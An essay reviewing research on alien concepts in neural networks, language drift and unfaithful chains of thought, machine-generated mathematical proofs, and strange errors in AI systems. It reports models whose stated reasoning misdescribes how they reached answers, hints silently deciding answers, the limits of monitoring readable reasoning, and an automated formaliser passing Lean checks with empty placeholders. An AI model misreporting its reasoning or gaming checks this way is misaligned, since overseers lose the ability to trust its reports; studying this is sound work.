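They begin with a mathematical argument. Suppose the units in a network could take any value on a continuous scale. The network would then have infinitely many possible internal states. A property of those states, such as "the model is representing Paris", picks out some of them, so every set of states counts as a property. A description is a finite string of symbols, and one can list all such strings, shortest first and alphabetically within each length.

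Now take an endless list of different states and define a new property so that the first state has it if and only if that state lacks the property given by the first description, the second state has it if and only if that state lacks the property given by the second description, and so on. The new property differs from every described property in at least one state, so none of the descriptions picks it out. There are therefore more properties than descriptions, because the descriptions are countable and the properties are uncountable. Adding a word for the missing property wouldn't solve the problem, because the same construction would produce another property with no description.

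The argument is valid, but little about trained models follows from it, because most of the properties it counts are arbitrary collections of states that no model uses. Similarly, there are more lengths between zero and one metre than there are finite descriptions, but carpenters can still measure accurately enough for their work. Pierucci and colleagues accept this limitation and say that whether trained models use any distinctions beyond human concepts is an empirical question.

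The argument also depends on the idealisation. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of states, and one could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues reply that the list could be impossibly long. Ten units that are each either on or off have 1,024 states and therefore 2^1024 properties. A full list of yes-or-no answers, one for each state, describes a property in 1,024 bits. Fewer than one in a thousand properties has a description shorter than 1,014 bits, so almost all of them are practically impossible to summarise.

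But the property a trained network computes isn't chosen at random from all those properties. The network's weights fit in a finite file, so the file and the instructions for running it already describe any distinction the network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that networks do well on new cases by using regularities, and that regularities make short descriptions possible. A property that nobody can summarise would usually be useless for prediction.

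The optimists could still be wrong, because a finite description may be one that nobody understands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that compressing a file doesn't obviously make it clearer. The dispute is about which descriptions mean something to people, so counting descriptions can't settle it.

Pierucci and colleagues make a better argument, based on how researchers search. Many methods start with a human concept, such as refusal or truthfulness, and look for it in the network. Others start with the network, but researchers judge them by whether people can label what they find. Both kinds of method would mostly find familiar concepts even if unfamiliar ones were common. This is a good reason not to treat past successes as a fair sample of the network's concepts, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar ones exist.

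### Locating a representation before interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers designate a representation when they specify which part or pattern of the network they are studying, for example by giving its coordinates or a procedure for finding it. They interpret it when they say what distinction it stands for in human terms. Researchers designated the directions from AlphaZero without fully interpreting them.

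Their proposed experiments leave interpretation until last. Researchers would look for an internal structure that recurs across many different inputs, then strengthen or remove it to see whether the output changes consistently. They would compare these effects with those of random changes of the same size, since almost any large disturbance will affect a network. They would also fix the procedure in advance and repeat it on fresh data, because anyone who searches enough structures and outcomes will find some striking match by chance.

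The outcome could be something as odd as whether the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a". To weigh the evidence, Pierucci and colleagues suggest dividing the probability of the results if the structure has an effect of its own by their probability if it has none. A ratio of 20 would favour a real effect, but it wouldn't show that the structure is beyond human concepts. (The rule about the letter "a" is arbitrary but perfectly easy to state.)

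Next, researchers would map how the structure relates to others, and only then try to label it. A good candidate for a xeno-representation would keep the same position and effects, but every proposed label would fit badly or vary from one method to another. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected cadence in music, an exception that changes a legal rule and a late step that changes a program's result. "Broken expectation" roughly covers these, but the model might be using something more precise. They haven't carried out this programme, and their examples are hypothetical.

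### Not yet named, or impossible to name

Even a perfect candidate for an alien concept would show only that nobody has found a good label for it so far. Translating a concept into human terms even once proves that it wasn't alien, but a failure may just mean that the teaching was poor, the examples were badly chosen or the people needed more time.

Researchers could use Ludwig and Mullainathan's procedure to learn more when people fail to name a feature. They could show people pairs of cases that differ mainly in that feature, give them feedback, and test them on new pairs. If people learn to tell the cases apart and agree on a description of the difference, a second group could use that description to sort fresh cases. If the second group's answers match the network's, people now have a name for the feature.

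People might instead learn to sort new cases without being able to say how. That would suggest they can learn the feature but have no word for it yet, as may be true of AlphaZero's concepts. Schut and colleagues note that a new concept may need a new term, because any description in existing words will make it sound like a familiar one.

To support the claim that a feature cannot be named, researchers would need to show that many people keep failing to learn it, even with different teaching methods and whatever instruments and notes they want. They would also need to show that another network learns it easily from the same examples, which would mean the examples contain enough information. Finally, they would have to rule out that the feature is a mixture of several ordinary ones, since people may fail to name a mixture even if they would recognise its parts at once. The chess study can't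 provide this evidence, because its researchers discarded most of their candidates before showing any to a grandmaster.

A lasting failure to form a concept of some feature of a network would not prove that people could never form one. People can't see ultraviolet light, and practice with coloured cards would never have taught them to, but they have a clear concept of it because physicists built instruments and a theory. Proving that no future instrument or theory could do the same for the network's feature would require an account of the limits of human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for a formal version of such an account but don't claim to have one.

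## Correct reasoning and proofs that people cannot follow

A language model that writes a chain of thought puts some of its working into words, which a reviewer can read without first finding and naming features inside the network. But the words can become odd while the answers stay correct. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained a small model on school arithmetic and gave it a problem in which Aaron has 25 jewels and Siobhan has 2 fewer. The model wrote "2 - 25 = 23" and correctly answered 23. In another problem, a dog's grooming costs $100 and the groomer takes 30% off. The model wrote that the dog itself cost $100 and took the discount off that price, but still got the correct answer, $70.

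Larger models have written much stranger things. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning that the evaluation group METR uncovered, with lines such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's o3 model writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Researchers call it language drift when a model's written reasoning moves away from ordinary human language during training.

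### Whether the odd text helps

Text like this might be a private shorthand that the model uses or a useless by-product of training. Arun Jose's paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) seemed to support the first explanation. Jose found illegible passages in the reasoning of several leading models, and removing those passages considerably harmed performance, as Sullivan and Koller summarise it.

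Part of that evidence has since fallen apart. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated Jose's experiment on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both runs used the same 100 difficult science questions with three answers to each, and a language model graded the reasoning for illegibility. The main difference was the company that hosted R1:

| Run | Average illegibility | Correct | Incorrect |
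|---|---|---|---|
| Jose's, hosted by Targon | 4.3 | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Repeat, hosted by Novita | 2.3 | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. The gibberish disappeared in the repeat. Jose's run got 78% of the questions wrong where its reasoning was least legible, while the repeat got 48% of those same questions wrong. The most likely explanation is that the first host had set the model up badly. Jose agreed that faulty hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

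Jose still thinks that models get some use out of illegible text. The repeat experiment doesn't rule this out, because it only compares illegible reasoning with legible reasoning, and illegible reasoning could be the worse of the two but still better than none. Nostalgebraist suspects that R1's gibberish didn't help at all, but didn't test this, and thinks the odd wording of OpenAI's models is a different phenomenon. The commenter who quoted o3 also doubts that its wording is a shorthand, since an efficient code would be unlikely to repeat a word several times in a row.

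### Measuring drift

Sullivan and Koller try to explain where drift comes from, and they start by turning it into a number. Write x for a question, z for the reasoning text and y for the answer. P(z, y | x) is the probability that a person would respond to x with that text and that answer, and π(z, y | x) is the same probability for the model. The language drift of π is

LD(π) = E[ D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ],

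where the average runs over the questions people ask. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is the average of ln(P/π) over everything people would write. It is zero if the model writes exactly what people write, in the same proportions. It grows as the model becomes less likely to produce things that people produce. If people give some response a tenth of the time and the model gives it one time in a thousand, that response contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001), or about 0.46. Nobody can write down the whole of P, but the theorems only need it to exist.

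Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and the model gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it isn't. The expected reward is therefore the average of π(y | x), the model's total probability of reaching the right answer y to problem x through any intermediate text z, so it doesn't depend on which text the model uses to get there.

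Drift therefore has no upper limit. A model could always write the one text people would be least likely to write, and then give the right answer. If we mix the original model with this one, using the original 1/2 of the time, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on, the expected reward never falls, so each mixture counts as a legitimate next stage of training. But the probability of every normal text shrinks towards zero, and drift grows without bound.

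By contrast, supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a fixed collection of worked examples, each made up of a question, a reasoning text and an answer. The model's error is the average of −ln π(z, y | x) over those examples. If the model becomes very unlikely to write one of the example texts, that example's term becomes huge, so the model can't move arbitrarily far from the examples as long as its average error doesn't rise above its starting value. The examples are a fixed distance from ordinary human language, so drift from ordinary language also has a finite limit, assuming that the source of the examples gives at least some probability to anything a person might write. The limit may still be large, for instance if the examples use a peculiar format.

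These two theorems show only what can happen. Rewarding right answers does not in itself push a model towards the least human-like text, and Sullivan and Koller themselves cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the model it started from.

### What a limit on drift would cost

The third theorem is more worrying. Sullivan and Koller prove that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward. The best possible model always gives the answer most likely to be right. People sometimes give other answers, which this model never does, so its drift is infinite. Any model under a cap therefore earns less reward than the best one, and mixing in a little of the best one would raise its reward and take it over the cap. Sullivan and Koller infer that developers must accept more and more drift to keep improving their models this way, and that people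 may not be able to keep reasoning readable enough to monitor without losing performance.

A yes-or-no task shows how little the theorem demands. Suppose people are right 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write down. A model writes exactly the same reasoning texts in the same proportions, but then gives the right answer 99% of the time. All its drift comes from the answers:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0.14.

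For a model that is right 99.99% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.60. A cap of 0.60 therefore limits the reward, as the theorem requires, but it results in one wrong answer in 10,000, and readers could not tell the model's reasoning from a person's.

By contrast, a model can write gibberish half the time and still have little drift. If it copies people the other half, it is at least half as likely as people are to write any given human text, so its drift is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, which is hardly more than that of the perfectly readable model. The theorem is correct, but it is about drift, which doesn't track how well people can read the text.

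Sullivan and Koller grant that the drift in their theorem can lie wholly in the answers, but argue that this can't be harmless on problems most people get wrong. People's reasoning on such problems is mostly wrong too, so a model that kept their usual reasoning but gave right answers would be attaching those answers to wrong arguments, and the words would no longer mean what they used to.

But a model doesn't have to keep people's usual reasoning. Suppose 1% of human attempts succeed, with arguments that other people can follow. A model could write arguments like those 99% of the time and fail in the ways people usually do the other 1%. Its drift would be about 4.5, far above anything in the yes-or-no task, even though a person could have written every word. On this measure, a model drifts when it succeeds more often than people do, whether or not they can follow its arguments.

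### Drift on unfamiliar tasks

The evidence that drift makes reasoning harder to read comes from experiments. Sullivan and Koller suspected that drift happens mainly when a task is new to the model. If a model can already do the task, training only has to bring out that ability. If it can't, it has to find new behaviour by trial and error, and may pick up new ways of writing in the process.

They trained three small models on the same school arithmetic problems, five times with rewards for right answers and five times on worked examples. To measure legibility, they cut each reasoning text off at ten different points and showed the pieces, without the question, to three other language models. These readers had to guess which answer the text was leading to. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, likewise judge reasoning by what weaker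 models can do with it. In the last column, a number below zero means that the readers found the reward-trained text harder to follow:

| Model | Right before training | Right after rewards | Right after examples | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering instead of making up another question. It showed no extra drift. Llama and Gemma had to learn the task and became harder to read, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy.

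This is what the hypothesis predicts, but it amounts to one contrast between Qwen and two weaker models on one set of problems, and Qwen may differ from them in other ways. The readers were also small language models. A person can follow most of the odd samples that Sullivan and Koller print, including the one about the jewels, without much trouble. They didn't test the third theorem, though they point out that DeepSeek's developers made an earlier model's reasoning more readable with a penalty for mixing languages, and lost some performance. (How to train for readable reasoning is a separate question.)

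Sullivan and Koller had reward-trained copies of a model read each other's text. The copies had the same starting weights and training problems, and differed only in the random seed. For Llama and Gemma, the reward-trained copies were worse at this than copies trained on examples, so each seems to have drifted in its own direction. If one AI is used to read another's reasoning, a closely related model may therefore be no better at it than an unrelated one.

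### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model's explanation can also be easy to follow and still misdescribe how it reached its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, traces how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. The model ran two processes in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out only that the last digit was 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and adding the tens.

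The model's description of its method is wrong, but the real method isn't strange. Most people would accept the sum's rough size and last digit as a reason for answering 95, and some add in their heads that way. The model learned one way to add and learned from human writing how people explain addition, and nothing forced the two to match. Someone who read only the explanation would have seen a sensible reason for the answer, but not the one the model used.

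Many researchers take such explanations at face value. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) surveyed papers that use chains of thought and found that a quarter treated them as a way to make a model interpretable. The share was higher among papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27).

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, let it finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed that share. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important, but the first made no difference, while the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the model's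 final, correct answer from about 52% to about 94%.

Steps that clearly shifted the chance by more than 10 percentage points were rare, at 1.8% of steps for the model they studied most. The researchers then trained other language models to find those steps from the text alone. When the final answer was wrong, 55–60% of the steps these models ranked highest were important, which is about as many as the noise in the measurements allowed. But when the final answer was right, only 8–16% were, although the noise would have allowed about 72%. Models without this training did worse.

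Nobody has run this test with human readers, who might do better or worse. The measure also differs from how readers usually judge a step's importance. If a model would nearly always have written some version of a line, the line scores close to zero, even if the argument would fail without it. A critic that picks out the logically necessary lines hasn't misunderstood the argument, but it can't tell where the model might have reasoned differently.

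Du and colleagues also gave a model 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked who was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one important step. When the prompt suggested an answer, the share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. It still wrote out its reasoning, but the hint had usually determined its answer before the reasoning began.

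Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) collects more results of this kind. In one, strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. In another, 30–60% of the reasoning steps in several openly available models had hardly any effect on their answers to maths questions. But the reasoning text does sometimes affect the answer. When Sullivan and Koller gave their models reasoning written for a different problem, the probability of the original answer dropped for every model, and by more than 80 percentage points for Qwen.

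Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that some well-known critical results came from a training quirk that newer models don't share. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning. In May 2026, OpenAI released the reasoning behind a famous geometry result as a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

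### The First Proof trial

Mathematical proofs avoid this difficulty. If every step of a proof follows from what came before, the theorem is true, however the machine came up with the steps. Software can check the steps once somebody has translated the proof into a formal language such as Lean. So we can settle whether the reasoning is correct and then ask what, if anything, is still strange about it.

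In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), which contains ten questions from their own research. They had already answered each question with a proof of about five pages or less, but had kept the answers off the internet so that no AI system could look them up. They encrypted the proofs and gave the public about a week to try the questions.

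In the team's own tests, publicly available systems had one try at each of the ten questions and produced essentially correct answers to two. One of these answers was better than the human solution. Tamara Kolda, who had set the question, wrote that the machine's method needed less computation and rested on an insight she had missed but found obvious in hindsight. She then found the main idea in an older paper, which the machine hadn't cited.

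AI companies did better with their own unreleased models. OpenAI's *First Proof?* (2026) contains attempts at all ten questions. According to Orzel's *Beauty Is a Trap?*, about seven of the questions received a valid proof from at least one entrant. Most of those proofs involved some human supervision, so the trial doesn't show exactly what the systems could do alone.

### Srivastava's inequality

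The fourth question, from Nikhil Srivastava of the University of California, Berkeley, concerns how spread out the roots of a polynomial are when all of them are real numbers. Each root has a sum, found by adding 1/(distance) to every other root, with roots on one side counted as positive and roots on the other as negative. Squaring these sums and adding the squares gives a number Φ. Φ is large when the roots are crowded, so 1/Φ measures how spread out they are.

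A standard operation combines two such polynomials of the same degree into a third. If the first has roots 3 and −3 and the second has roots 4 and −4, the combination has roots 5 and −5. The first polynomial's roots are 6 apart, so Φ = 1/36 + 1/36 = 1/18 and its spread is 18. The second has a spread of 32, and the combination has a spread of 50, which equals 18 + 32. The question was whether, for polynomials of any degree, the spread of the combination is always at least the sum of the two original spreads.

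It is, as Garza-Vargas, Srivastava and Stier (2026) proved in *Finite Free Information Inequalities*. They asked how the roots of the combination move when the roots of one of the original polynomials move slightly, which links the crowding of one set of roots to the crowding of the other. They then treated the combination as a slice of a polynomial in many variables and used a convexity result that other mathematicians had already proved for such polynomials. OpenAI's model also found a proof, which Garza-Vargas and colleagues call "significantly different from ours". Somebody has since formalised the model's proof in Lean, so its correctness isn't in doubt.

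Orzel, a physicist who once taught Srivastava, attended Srivastava's public lecture about the trial, "The Uncanny Valley of Proof". According to Orzel, Srivastava accepted that the proof was correct but described his reaction with words that included "repulsed". Each step was valid and reasonable, but no overall idea connected them. Orzel describes the proof as a series of steps that prompt the response "Yes, you can do that, but why?"

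This is one mathematician's reaction, as a friendly listener remembered it. Srivastava had spent a long time with his own rival proof, and someone with no stake in the problem might have minded less. Still, his complaint is specific enough to examine.

### Proofs that show why

Philosophers of mathematics distinguish proofs that only show that a theorem is true from proofs that also show why. A standard example of the first kind is the proof by induction that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. The formula works for n = 1. If it works for n, then adding the next number gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1), which equals (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, so it also works for n + 1. Every step is valid, but the proof does not explain where the formula comes from or why it contains a 2.

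Another way to add the numbers from 1 to n is to write them in a row, then write them again underneath in reverse order. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together come to n(n + 1). One row is half of that, which makes it obvious why the formula n(n + 1)/2 has a 2 in it.

Mark Steiner argued in *Mathematical Explanation* (1978) that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, so that changing the property shows how the result changes with it. The second proof passes this test. It depends on the numbers being evenly spaced, so the same trick works for 5, 8, 11 and 14, where the four columns of 19 total 76 and the sum is half of that, 38. The inductive proof starts from a known formula and does not show what the formula for the new list would be.

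Garza-Vargas and colleagues' proof does well by this standard. The same approach yields a matching theorem about derivatives when the combination of two polynomials is replaced with the derivative of one. The approach also helps identify when the two sides of the inequality are equal, and the researchers recover several known theorems from a neighbouring field by letting the degree grow without limit.

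In *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014), Marc Lange argues that a theorem calls for an explanation when it has a striking feature, such as a symmetry, and that a proof explains the theorem by using a similar feature of the problem. Whether a proof explains anything therefore depends partly on what people find striking. A machine's proof that seems pointless today could become explanatory if mathematicians noticed a feature of the problem that they had overlooked.

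These accounts help explain what Srivastava was missing. A valid proof is as good a reason to believe a theorem as anyone could want, so accepting the theorem because of the proof isn't strange. But someone who asks "why?" may also want to know why the theorem holds, which is the question that concerns Steiner and Lange, or why the prover chose this step over the many other valid ones. When a proof has a central idea, that idea often explains both. Without one, a reader can accept each line and still not see where the argument is going. This can happen even when the proof uses only ordinary mathematical concepts.

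Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge. Srivastava's reaction fits the claim that it isn't sufficient. But a correct proof of an open problem would surely be worth something even if nobody enjoyed it, because people would at least know whether to look for an explanation of why the statement is true or why it is false.

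### Machine proofs that people took up

Other machine proofs have been much better received. In spring 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve a problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1966. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that specialists had always begun by translating the problem into the language of probability. ChatGPT skipped that step, though its solution still implicitly connected the numbers with probability. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman compared the solution to a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention".

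In his lecture, Srivastava contrasted his own case with a machine's solution to an Erdős problem, which Orzel is fairly certain was this one. Srivastava found that the machine's argument had the right kind of logic as a story, even though it began with the less attractive of two obvious moves. So a proof can start with a step that mathematicians find unattractive and still make good sense to them as a whole.

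Another machine proof needed human work before other people could use it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Washington Post quotes the mathematician Noga Alon calling the disproof a "spectacular solution". Alon and eight others checked the argument and published it in a more familiar form. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, stresses that experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the proof before their field could absorb it.

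According to Park, Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, wrote that if a person had submitted the result to the field's most prestigious journal, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. The model had used tools from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had built for unrelated purposes, and people still had to rework the argument before others could build on it. A strange proof can therefore be a first draft. If people can rework it until the steps make sense to them, the strangeness came from how the machine presented the argument or from a detour it took, not from the theorem.

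Orzel wonders whether a taste for elegance has made mathematicians overlook proofs they could have found. A reader replied that the taste may have been practical. People who have to explore every approach by hand have reason to prefer ideas they can test quickly, and elegant ideas tend to be quick to test. Machines can try the inelegant ideas too, so on this view elegance matters less for finding proofs than it used to.

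Understanding a proof helps people use it and catch mistakes in it. One of the failed attempts in First Proof's own tests concerned surfaces in four-dimensional space, and Mohammed Abouzaid judged that it could be repaired with a lot of calculation. His own proof avoids most of that calculation, and experts can readily extend it to other spaces, where the repaired version would become extremely burdensome. Even before he found the faulty line, Abouzaid knew that the attempt must contain a gap, because it never addressed whether its choices at different corners and edges were compatible.

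Srivastava could reject an earlier attempt at his problem in the same way. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had produced pages of argument that never mentioned the crowding of the two original sets of roots or used the fact that the roots are real. The inequality is false without that condition, so no such argument could have worked, and he knew it contained an error without having to find it.

A check in Lean would also have exposed both failures, but only if somebody had first translated the mathematics that the arguments rely on into Lean. Park writes that when one team set an automated system to formalise the result about unit distances, the system filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. Another team completed the formalisation by assuming the two deepest theorems. In both cases, only someone who understood the proof could see what the software had checked.

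## Strange errors and how far a good record justifies reliance

People can check a proof without knowing how a machine came up with it. For a diagnosis or a loan decision, a reviewer usually has only the system's record on past cases to go on. That record matters more when the system relies on patterns the reviewer doesn't recognise as reasons, because the reviewer then has little idea what would make those patterns fail. The philosophers Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) argue in *Learning to Live with Strange Error* that even an excellent record leaves out what the system's rare mistakes are like.

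### Subtle and radical errors

Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if it is subtle and radical. An error is subtle if it results from a change in the input that people don't notice or think is irrelevant to the question. It is radical if anyone who knew the right answer would find the system's answer wildly wrong.

Adversarial examples, such as the panda picture that a network labelled "gibbon", are subtle too, but they needn't be radical. An attacker who gets a network to mistake a husky for a malamute has succeeded. People also make adversarial examples on purpose, whereas strange errors can happen by accident. Rathkopf and Heinrichs point to ImageNet-A, a set of photographs researchers hand-picked because networks get them badly wrong.

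Rathkopf and Heinrichs trace radical errors to a difference in how people and machines arrange the possible answers. Someone who can't see an elephant clearly may call it a hippopotamus, because the two seem similar to people, but a network's second choice may be something completely different. This can happen only if there are many possible answers, so it is unclear whether a test that just reports whether a disease is present can make a radical error. A system that chooses among hundreds of neurological diseases could more easily make one. They imagine such a system diagnosing meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour because of a pattern in the data that nobody can identify.

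A radical error isn't necessarily harmful. Nobody is hurt if a photo album files a cube under "hippopotamus", but someone may die if a yes-or-no test misses their cancer.

A reviewer can therefore use a strange basis to predict some features of future mistakes, but not all. If a classifier gets a picture right partly through a faint pattern that people can't see, some of its mistakes will probably be subtle, because the pattern can change without anyone noticing. Whether they are also radical depends on which answers the system can give. The felt-pad lender can only approve or refuse an application, so its mistakes are bad loans and lost customers, however odd the basis.

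### Roger and the oncologist

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is usually right. To test it, Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who judges 950 of 1,000 cases correctly and a medical AI that gets 990 right. The two reach different answers about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. If justification depends only on the record, the AI's answer is better justified.

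Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply with a thought experiment from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A man named Roger says which photographs show cubes. He is nearly always right, but occasionally he calls a cube a hippopotamus. One such answer would make most people doubt that Roger knows what a cube is, even though it hardly changes his accuracy.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that justification depends on the kind of errors as well as their number. People can usually judge a human expert by the number of errors alone, because they make the same kinds of mistake themselves and know roughly what to expect. They don't have this background knowledge about a machine.

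The oncologist case is an awkward example, because eligibility is a yes-or-no question and leaves little room for a radical error. A simpler reason for caution is that the AI's 99% accuracy is measured over all cases, and here the oncologist disagrees with it. If the oncologist is right 95% of the time and the two make their mistakes independently, only the AI is right in 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95% of cases, and only the oncologist in 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95%. So when they disagree, the AI is right about 84% of the time, which still favours the AI, but much less strongly than its record suggests.

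The cost of errors can reverse the preference. Suppose each of the oncologist's 50 errors costs 1 unit of harm, for a total of 50. Of the AI's 10 errors, 8 cost 1 and the other 2 cost 50, for a total of 108. The AI makes a fifth as many errors and does more than twice the harm. (The break-even point is 21. If each of the two bad errors cost less than that, the AI would do less harm overall.)

### Putting a price on unknown errors

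A reliabilist can accept all this and also count how severe the errors are. The usual formula for a model's risk can include larger penalties for worse mistakes. On the numbers above, a record that weighted errors by severity would favour the oncologist, and justification would still depend only on the record.

This works for kinds of error that have already turned up or that somebody can imagine. Suppose the AI has made no serious error in 1,000 test cases. If its true rate were 3 in 1,000, it would have only about a 5% chance of doing that, so the hospital can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But to get the expected harm, the hospital has to multiply the rate by the harm each error would do, which the test doesn't measure. Three errors could do 150 units of harm in total or 15,000, depending on whether each does 50 or 5,000.

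The reply is weaker for systems with a few fixed outputs. Whatever makes the lender's model go wrong, the lender can't lose more on one applicant than it lent. A broken pattern could still cause errors on thousands of loans at once, but that would make errors more frequent without introducing an unknown kind of harm.

Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* offers a different defence. Humphreys held that a single egregious error can be enough reason to stop calling a system reliable, even if its success rate barely changes. Durán's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Software that had worked properly on the older Ariane 4 had tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format too small for the number.

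Durán thinks the right response depends on why the error happened. An error that doesn't recur when someone reruns the program under similar conditions may be bad luck. If a face-recognition system fails because people have started wearing masks, its users can suspend their trust until people stop wearing them or the system improves. Sometimes the original grounds for trust were wrong, as with a network that supposedly identified criminals from their faces with about 95% accuracy but was not based on any theory of crime. In other cases a check was missing. A system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were in her name, and her doctors could have found the mistake by looking at her history.

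These are sensible ways to avoid throwing out a good system after one mistake. But rerunning the program won't help much with an ordinary image classifier, which normally gives the same answer to the same picture. The other remedies require somebody to work out what went wrong, which is difficult when the cause is subtle. By contrast, anyone can understand the problem with the pets' prescriptions once they hear about it. Durán suspects that Humphreys wants more certainty than any theory of knowledge can provide. That may be true, but a hospital still has to decide how much to rely on a system before its first serious error.

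### A limit on how wrong an answer can be

Humphreys suggested amending reliabilism with a limit on strangeness. The relevant experts would judge how similar the possible answers are, and those judgements would give a distance d between any two answers. If g(X) is the system's answer to an input X and t(X) is the truth, the system counts as reliable only if

d(g(X), t(X)) ≤ δ for every possible X,

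where δ is a threshold that the experts agree on. Suppose they put a cube at distance 1 from a box and 9 from a hippopotamus, and set δ at 3. Roger could then call a cube a box now and again, but one hippopotamus would disqualify him.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs like the idea but raise two difficulties. First, the condition covers every possible input, so no finite test can establish that a system meets it. A system might pass on a million pictures and fail on the next one. Testers could say only that they haven't yet seen an answer beyond δ, which is close to what they do already. Second, the limit might rule out accurate systems in favour of less accurate ones. If a hospital rejected the AI for its strangeness and went back to the oncologist, it would accept 40 more errors per 1,000 cases, which is hard to defend unless the AI's errors are much worse.

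Similar answers can also have very different consequences. A system that mistakes a death cap for a look-alike edible mushroom would stay well within δ, but the mistake could kill someone. The limit controls how absurd an error looks, so a hospital would still need a separate estimate of harm.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs think the solution is a theory of which patterns produce strange errors, like the theory of artefacts that Buckner has called for. *The strangest error*, a blog post from the German supercomputing centre HLRS, replies that such a theory is impossible. It argues that the theory would have to predict a system's artefacts without running the system, which would take a general solution to the problem of induction, the puzzle behind "green" and "grue". That seems to ask too much of a theory. Engineers predict how bridges fail without solving the problem of induction, and researchers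 have already used the overlaps between features to predict attacks on toy networks. A theory that predicted some strange errors would be useful even if it missed others.

### Guessing where a model will fail

Without such a theory, people have to guess from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses using 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then estimated again. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, participants were good at predicting which related questions a person would get right, but much worse at predicting this for a language model.

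Vafa and colleagues show how this can make a better model less useful. One hypothetical model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. Users of the first soon learn to ask it only for arithmetic. Users of the second see it solve the hardest problems and trust it with all three kinds. If they ask it 100 questions of each kind, it gets 200 of 300 right, while the weaker model gets all 100 of its arithmetic questions right.

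The researchers then compared eight models, using a program trained on the survey answers to stand in for people. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For users who wanted to be 99% sure before relying on a model, it came last at 0.379, behind the small model Alpaca at 0.392. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong, so getting fewer wrong adds almost nothing to GPT-4's score. The gap with Alpaca is also small, and all eight models are now out of date.

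People seem to mispredict a model's errors because they treat it as a kind of person. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested ChatGPT on 414 school maths problems. It got 82% right and was no less accurate on the problems that people found hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on those.

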